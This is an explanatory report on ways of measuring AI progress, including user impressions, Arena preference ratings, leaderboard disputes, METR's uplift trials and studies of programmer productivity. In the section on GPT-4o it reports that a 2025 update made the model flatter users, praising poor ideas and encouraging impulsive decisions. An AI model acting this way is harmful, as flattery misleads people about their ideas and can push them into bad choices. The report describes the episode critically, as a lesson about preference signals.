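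Users can also mistake a colder manner for a lack of ability, as those who petitioned for GPT-4o's return may have done with GPT-5. Or they may have valued warmth more than ability, which is a reasonable preference in a conversation. Blind comparisons, in which people don't know which model wrote which answer, remove the influence of a model's reputation but not of its manner.

One reader of *A Bear Case* admitted to being swayed by smart-sounding answers, but argued that people are much harder to fool if they try each new model on the same serious piece of work. Ruthenis agreed that models were improving in some ways, such as understanding research papers more accurately, and said the warning about personality concerned first impressions rather than careful tests.

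The warning could be correct even though Ruthenis badly underestimated how much models would improve. *A Bear Case* predicted that longer reasoning would probably not lead to AI solving mathematics, and conceded that its other predictions might fail if this one did. In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of open problems, and Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Experts and computers can check the proofs, so a pleasant manner cannot explain these results.

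### Answers that users cannot check

As models take on harder work, users become less able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A person who doesn't know graduate-level mathematics may find a correct proof and a subtly wrong one equally convincing. If an older model gives the wrong proof and a newer model gives the correct proof, this person sees no improvement. People can also overrate a model because they count mistakes they didn't notice as successes.

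Mistakes may also become harder to find. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, coding agents have gone from making simple syntax errors to making subtle conceptual ones, like those of a slightly careless junior programmer. A program with a syntax error usually fails at once, but one built on a mistaken assumption may run for months before anyone notices.

Even people who can check a model's work may not have time. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees responded by building monitoring tools, so their impression of a model comes partly from summaries and samples. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, so this problem is probably less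 severe elsewhere.

### What users notice and tests miss

Everyday use tests some of what people care about better than a benchmark does. A user's own requests are unlikely to be in a model's training data together with the answers, and no developer has tuned the model for that person's particular mix of work. Valentine noticed that models ignored his instructions about which flaws mattered. This was a serious fault in his product, but a test of whether a model can find flaws might not penalize it.

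Another founder who replied to him was trying to build an AI system to recommend products to customers. The founder was considering abandoning the project because it was almost impossible to get the model to admit that it lacked information. Tests that give no credit for a blank answer would have missed this fault. The same complaint would have been fair more than a year later about GPT-6.2 Astra, which was among the world's most capable models but had a far higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon. Part of the problem may be how people instruct models, as a reader replied that it helped to tell a model explicitly when to give up.

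Regular users also notice repetition. *AI #176 Part 1* describes a reader who was impressed by Claude Fable's first story, then noticed that it kept writing similar ones. A judge who sees only one story from each model can't notice this repetition. The same newsletter reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety and has published fiction, saw giant mistakes in the model's plots but still considered it a big step up from older models.

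People may also notice carelessness before it shows up in benchmarks. Humanity's First Exam exposed inconsistent answers through repeated tries, and someone who asks a model for the same kind of work every day is in effect running the same test.

A complaint about a current fault does not show whether the fault has become rarer. To judge progress, users would have to remember how often older models failed at similar tasks. They can report that a model still makes stupid mistakes much more reliably than they can report how the rate has changed since 2023.

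### What people think AI can do

Surveys show what larger groups of people believe AI can do, though most of the answers describe its ability at one time rather than how it has changed. Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and described it in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). About 9,700 people took part, according to IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A third of them said AI could do between 30% and 60% of their work tasks, 14% put the share between 60% and 90%, and about 4% thought it could do everything.

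The headlines of both that article and The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstate these figures. About half of the users said AI could do at least 30% of their tasks, and only about 18% said at least 60%. People who had chosen to use Claude were also likely to think better of it than the general public did. Even so, these users said AI could do more of their work than Anthropic would have estimated from how people in their occupations used Claude.

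Anthropic later compared its own staff with the American public. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees, and it published the results in October. The survey listed eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. 박정환's Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

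Anthropic's employees and the public agreed about AI's present abilities, which is surprising if people underrate AI because they use weaker models. The employees use the strongest models every day, so in that case they should have rated those abilities much higher than the public did. But the question was about what AI can do in general, and people may have answered from the news rather than from experience. The comparison also leaves out the 12% to 21% of public respondents, depending on the question, who answered "don't know", while employees could only skip a question. And the public panel, made up of online volunteers, did not include adults who don't use the internet.

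The groups differed much more on how useful they found AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's employees. The employees may do work that suits AI better, have better tools or be more skilled at using them, and they have a stake in the company's success. People can be wrong about how much faster AI makes them, so these answers show only how much time each group thinks it saves.

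## Preference votes and blind comparisons

In a preference vote, someone sends a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The voter judges specific answers, whereas people who answer a survey give a general opinion of AI. The largest collection of such votes belongs to Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

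### How votes become ratings

Visitors to Arena write their own requests. They can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad, and only then does the site reveal the models' names. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents, so Arena gives each model a rating that takes the opponents into account. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that the first beats the second is

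P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of being preferred by ten. These odds don't measure amounts of ability, for the reasons that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives about test scores.

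The formula comes from chess, where Elo ratings go up or down after every game. Arena first used the same procedure, but its results depended on the order in which votes arrived. LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. This suits language models better than chess players because a released model normally stays the same. When a company updates a model, Arena can list the versions separately. Users had wondered whether OpenAI's June 2023 update changed GPT-4's performance, and Arena now ranks the original March version 307th and the June version 318th.

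### From GPT-4 to the leaders of late 2026

According to Arena, the average rating of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A model with a lead that large would win more than 90% of the time. The rise exaggerates the improvement over GPT-4, the best model at the time, because the first leaderboard, published early that month, ranked only open models such as Vicuna and Koala, which were much weaker. LMSYS added GPT-4 a week later.

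A single leaderboard gives a better comparison. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, ranked a few places above the original GPT-4, so GPT-4's rating was at most 1,305. Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore at least 222 points ahead, and the formula gives it at least a 78% chance that a voter would prefer it to GPT-4. If GPT-4's rating was 1,285, the chance would be 80%.

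The newest models' Arena scores are much closer together. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat the model in 15th place only 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1,502 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503. But on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Fable 5.2 scored almost 20 points more than Opus 4.6, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September.

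Some tiny models also rank above GPT-4. Google's Gemma 3 4B ranked 295th and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B ranked 305th. They have about 4 billion and 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and models of this size can run on an ordinary laptop. Small models have improved since 2023, but they can store far fewer facts than large ones. Their ranking above GPT-4 suggests that voters reward something besides knowledge and problem-solving.

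### Why ratings from different years may not match

Only the differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixes the scale by giving one model a set rating. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* did this by holding Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1,114 points. Even with a fixed anchor, a model's rating can change when the site, the voters or their requests change.

In May 2025, for example, LMArena's redesigned site let people continue a conversation after voting. Two newly chosen models then answered the follow-up, and both received the winning answer from the previous round as context. About 70% of votes still came from the first round. When LMArena included the later rounds, the ratings of all Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose, although none of these models had changed. Gemini models did better in later rounds if the earlier answer also came from a Gemini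 model.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records many other adjustments. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repetitive requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and revised its weighting of comparisons to correct for some models appearing less often than others. In May 2026 it added votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats had longer and harder requests, and users favoured the answer on the left, so Arena had to correct for that too.

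Recalculating all the ratings together removes some of these problems, so the 78% estimate uses one leaderboard rather than ratings published years apart. It is still a prediction, because Arena stops showing most old models to visitors, and the comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore depends on a chain of models that competed with one another in between. The chain works only if preferences are as consistent as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. Most of GPT-4's votes also reflect the requests and expectations of an earlier period.

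### What voters reward besides ability

In 2024 many people were puzzled that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high while Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters liked long, well-formatted answers. To test this, they added style to the rating calculation:

chance that the left answer wins = σ(strength of left model − strength of right model + effect of style differences)

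Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. The style differences are the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens (fragments of text) counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 33% between answers of 20 and 40. The calculation estimates from the votes how much each feature helps an answer win, then rates the models as if their answers had the same style.

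Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. These results give some support to users who had thought Claude was underrated.

The correction may also remove some real quality. A model that explains its reasoning writes more, and voters may prefer its answer because of the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate style from quality with votes alone, and they propose experiments that would vary style at random. Arena later made the correction standard for its text leaderboard, so the 78% estimate applies to answers of similar style. In actual use, voters might prefer the newer model more or less often than that.

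Things other than formatting can also please a reader. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and positive or negative tone. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, customized to appeal to voters, came second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". In November 2026, the public Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 95th, though the style correction and later votes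 have also affected these positions.

### Private tests and the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, researchers from several universities and Cohere, a language model developer, published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that companies could test several unnamed versions of a model on the site and publish only the best one's rating. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

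Picking the best of many results exaggerates a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, one received 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. A company that submitted 27 identical copies with that margin and kept the highest rating would gain an average of about 21 points from luck alone.

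LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied, correctly, that the two ratings were within the expected error, but a company exploits such errors when it chooses its highest rating. LMArena's stronger reply was that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release. It calculated a gain of only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger but inconsistent gains from a simulation, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

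If the versions really differ, choosing among them has a lasting effect. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests, and the versions received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. Luck could explain much of that gap, but if voters truly preferred the second version, new votes would confirm its lead. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps companies find their best models. Whether those models are the best depends on whether the answers Arena's voters prefer also help people with their work.

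Companies can also use Arena data to train models on the kinds of requests that voters send. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

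Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competed on the leaderboard and LMArena depended on its own reputation. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. It also promised to mark some new ratings as provisional, and introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025.

Private testing matters most when the top models are only a few points apart. It can't easily explain the whole gain since GPT-4. Even if selection accounted for 100 of Gemini 4 Carbon's points, the model would still be 122 points ahead of GPT-4 and expected to win 67% of the time. Training aimed at Arena's voters is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many points it has added.

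### GPT-4o's flattery and its loyal users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise poor ideas, endorse people's doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

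Flattery can win a comparison even though it makes an assistant worse. People may enjoy a single warm reply, but they learn that the praise is meaningless when they get it for every idea.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of people asked for the older model back. They may have preferred it mainly because it was familiar, but Arena's voters gave similar results without knowing which model wrote each answer. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that made the model flatter users, ranked 101st. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort ranked 113th, and GPT-5 Chat ranked 126th. Ratings in that part of the list are so close that GPT-4o and GPT-5 at high effort are probably less than 10 points apart. People who told OpenAI that GPT-5 was no better to talk to may therefore have been describing their conversations accurately. GPT-5 was far ahead of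 earlier OpenAI models at long programming tasks, but little of that advantage appears in the votes.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then only paying customers could use it, so this share understates how many people wanted to.

### Blind tests between generations

Companies also run their own blind comparisons. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 requests, which would be a lead of about 149 points on Arena's scale. Although GPT-4 impressed many people in March 2023, GPT-3.5 still won about three in ten of these comparisons.

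GPT-4.5, the next numbered model, made less of an impression. When it was released in February 2025, OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% of everyday requests and 63% of professional ones. Karpathy then asked the public to vote on five pairs of answers from the two models, and most voters preferred GPT-4o in four of them. He wondered whether people with good taste had been outvoted or those who saw an improvement had imagined it. Five requests are too few to tell which, especially since Karpathy chose them.

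After GPT-5 launched, an anonymous programmer built a website that let people choose between short, plainly formatted answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported that among people who posted their results, more preferred GPT-5, but a substantial share preferred GPT-4o. People who post their results are not a representative sample, and short answers reveal little about a reasoning model's abilities.

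One person can hardly detect gains of this size. If a new model wins 57% of the time, a user would need about 400 blind comparisons to have a good chance of showing that it is better than the old one. If it wins 78% of the time, as Gemini 4 Carbon should against GPT-4, about 20 would be enough.

In July 2026 Yuchen Jin, an AI entrepreneur, remarked that for 95% of daily uses Jin would fail a blind test of which model was which. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns telling models apart, which is different from choosing the better one. A person might recognize a model by its frequent emojis without finding it more useful. If the same split held for preferences, so that a new model was clearly better on 5% of requests and voters chose at random on the rest, it would win 52.5% of the time and lead by only 17 rating points. The lead would be the same whether the new model wrote slightly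 less awkward emails in those cases or solved problems that no earlier model could.

### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer a person prefers at first sight, on a request that person happened to make. In mid-2025 LMArena classified 37% of requests as hard and 26% as coding, with some counted in both groups. Only 5.5% met the standard for the Expert leaderboard it introduced that November, so the overall rating mostly reflects requests that fall short of that standard. LMArena found that the requests that met it separated models more sharply.

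Voters also usually choose before learning how well an answer works in practice. Few will first run a long program, look up every reference or follow a plan for a month. In June 2026 Arena added a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signals from the work itself, such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again. Customers who switch to a newer model after weeks of use also express a preference, based on more experience than most votes.

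But a first impression is close to what matters for someone who mainly wants a pleasant and helpful reply to an everyday question. On that measure, the best models have improved a good deal since GPT-4, but the leading models released during 2026 differed little from one another.

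## What trials and economic data show about working with AI

Votes show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether AI helps them get more done. Researchers can measure that with a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. Comparisons without randomization easily mislead, because programmers who use AI may have been faster to begin with, and people may use it mainly for easy work. Randomization spreads such differences evenly, apart from luck, so the remaining gap between the two groups is the effect of having AI, which researchers call uplift.

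A single trial measures the effect of one set of tools at one date, so the size of that effect doesn't show whether models have improved. To measure progress, researchers have to repeat the trial later with similar people and similar work, or give everyone AI and vary only the model. METR, which also measures time horizons, has tried to repeat a trial with programmers.

### METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers

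Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, AI could not make people look more productive just by leading them to write longer code or split one task into several.

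The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them, with any tool they liked. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and calculated the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. The table applies each forecast and result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

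| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they finished the study believing that it had sped them up. The estimated slowdown of 19% is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

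The participants could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, even after many hours of using it. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could contain the same error.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their code very well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done there, and its work was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. In screen recordings, they spent less time writing code and looking things up with AI, but more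 time writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. The study had only 16 participants, so the evidence for any one of these causes is weak.

The result is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, which was about an hour of an outsider's time. A two-hour job for someone with five years on a project could take an outsider much longer, so many of these tasks were probably beyond the model. The trial therefore doesn't conflict with the large gain in index scores between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it shows that the gain had not yet made the model useful for this kind of work. Nobody ran the same trial with GPT-4, and the slowdown might have been smaller with a weaker model if the programmers had given up on it sooner.

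### Why METR's second trial was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

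Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60. If the programmer keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because the trial still excludes the tasks that benefit most from AI.

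METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit enthusiastic AI users. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken them. Some produced different work with AI, for example with more tests or documentation.

Selection had affected the first trial too, though METR noticed a significant increase in the second. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new projects, which AI might have helped with more, because they were hard to define for the study. The post also warns that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

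Taken at face value, the two trials show that programmers who took part in both became considerably faster with AI. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it in the first trial and about 82 in the second, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But six of the original 16 programmers did not return, and the ten who did may have been unusual. They also had several more months of practice and new tools, including agents such as Claude Code, so better models may not explain the whole change. On the other hand, the second trial probably understated the speedup because programmers withheld some tasks. The trials can't show whether the new recruits became faster with AI, since nobody measured them in early 2025.

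METR thinks programmers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, states more firmly that recent models "cause material acceleration".

The refusals show that programmers valued AI more, but they don't prove that it had become much more useful. Participants in the first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so a strong preference for working with AI doesn't establish how much faster it makes anyone.

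If models keep improving, this kind of trial will become even harder to run. METR has considered shorter experiments, higher pay, and tasks that participants do not choose. In November 2026 it published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot in which every participant had AI and only the model differed.

### Estimates from surveys and from Anthropic

While looking for a better trial, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The survey distinguished speed from value, because someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

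These workers also thought AI's help had grown. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. These workers were much more likely to have noticed improvement than people who use chatbots only for simple tasks. However, their answers rely on memory, and the first figure is for a period when METR's trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. Both results could be right because the respondents did different kinds of work.

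METR gives several reasons to suspect exaggeration. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

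Output can serve as a check on such opinions, but the result depends on what a unit of output is worth. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line of code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. It depends heavily on the assumption about lines of code, and agents can easily write longer programs to do the same job.

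*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes another METR study, in which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

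This measure is more ambitious than the time to fix a bug because it tracks what the researchers were ultimately trying to produce, but it does so using benchmarks. Anyone who doubts that test scores reflect useful ability has the same reason to doubt that a faster rise in scores shows AI helping researchers.

### Medical advice and the person asking for it

The programmers in METR's trials had more knowledge of their projects than the AI could supply. People with medical questions often know less than a model can tell them, so a model should be more useful to them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led by the University of Oxford, that tested this. About 1,300 members of the British public read descriptions of someone falling ill, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what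 to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases, compared with fewer than 45% for the people using them.

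Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. People often described only some of the symptoms because they didn't know which details mattered, and the models answered based on these incomplete descriptions. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but people missed it in about half of those. The models typically suggested more than one condition, some of them wrong, and people had trouble telling which to take seriously.

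If a new model tested alone answered 99% of medical questions correctly instead of 95%, hardly any of these users would therefore benefit if they still described their symptoms as incompletely and misjudged the answers as often. A model that asked about missing symptoms and clearly ranked its suggestions could help much more, even if it knew no more medicine and scored no higher on an exam.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the trial's results apply to a generation of models that was more than two years old by late 2026. Later models may ask better questions, but only a repeat of the trial could show how much of the loss remains. The original result isn't evidence that models have stopped becoming more helpful to patients.

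### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Trials usually follow people for hours or weeks. To study longer periods, researchers have to use company records and separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted into the company's code. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so conditions were close to ideal.

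It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in the number of changes.

To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. If one developer went from 20 to 33 changes a month (1.65 times as many) while comparable developers went from 20 to 22 (1.1 times as many), the estimated effect of AI would be 1.65 divided by 1.1, or a 1.5-fold increase. By this estimate, AI raised output at the company by about 12% when developers first used it and by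 46% at April 2026 levels of use.

The true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times. The remaining increase came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once. If better AI code review caused it, for example, it is also an effect of AI, but this method can't measure an effect that all developers share. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing, but this may be because more productive people use AI more.

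Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were all released during the period, but He and colleagues found no clear extra gain in output for AI users over non-users after any of the three releases. This seems hard to reconcile with the accounts of programmers who described Opus 4.5 as a turning point. The share of changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose most steeply after that release and eventually reached about 90%, so the new model may have changed who wrote the code more than how much work got finished. But the estimates are imprecise, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6, and the comparison misses any benefit that reached both groups.

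Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the share of changes that humans reviewed fell from 89% before the order to 68% by the end, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. These figures would not capture faults that take a long time to appear.

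### From more code to more software

A company can accept twice as many code changes without giving its customers twice as much useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remained at each stage of production. They combined public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

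The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task on their own.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
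| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The 180% gain that people often quote from this study is the rise in commits, while releases rose only 30%. Someone who judged progress by lines of code would conclude that AI had revolutionized programming, even though the output of new software improved only moderately. For the same reason, it is risky to infer a researcher's productivity from the amount of code Anthropic merges.

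Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a "weak link" theory. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs together and prepare a release, so faster writing soon leaves those steps as the limit. The theory depends on how easily more code can make up for scarce human effort, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. With equal weights on code and human effort, and both starting at 1, the standard formula becomes

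output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and adding even more code would not noticeably increase it. The actual weights may differ from those in this example, but the pattern would be similar.

Demirer and colleagues found that the total gains in commits and releases grew as better tools arrived, but the newest kind of tool added less than the one before it. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gain in releases rose from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all the tools. Nearly all of that increase came from agents that work alongside the programmer, which raised releases by 20%. The effects followed the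 timing of major model launches, which suggests that practice with the tools was not the whole explanation.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown on the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four sites, and a growing share of new apps had practically no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it does not cover software that businesses write for themselves.

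Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted AI agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks and projects completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no evidence that the tasks had become larger. The delay was again in checking, as reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

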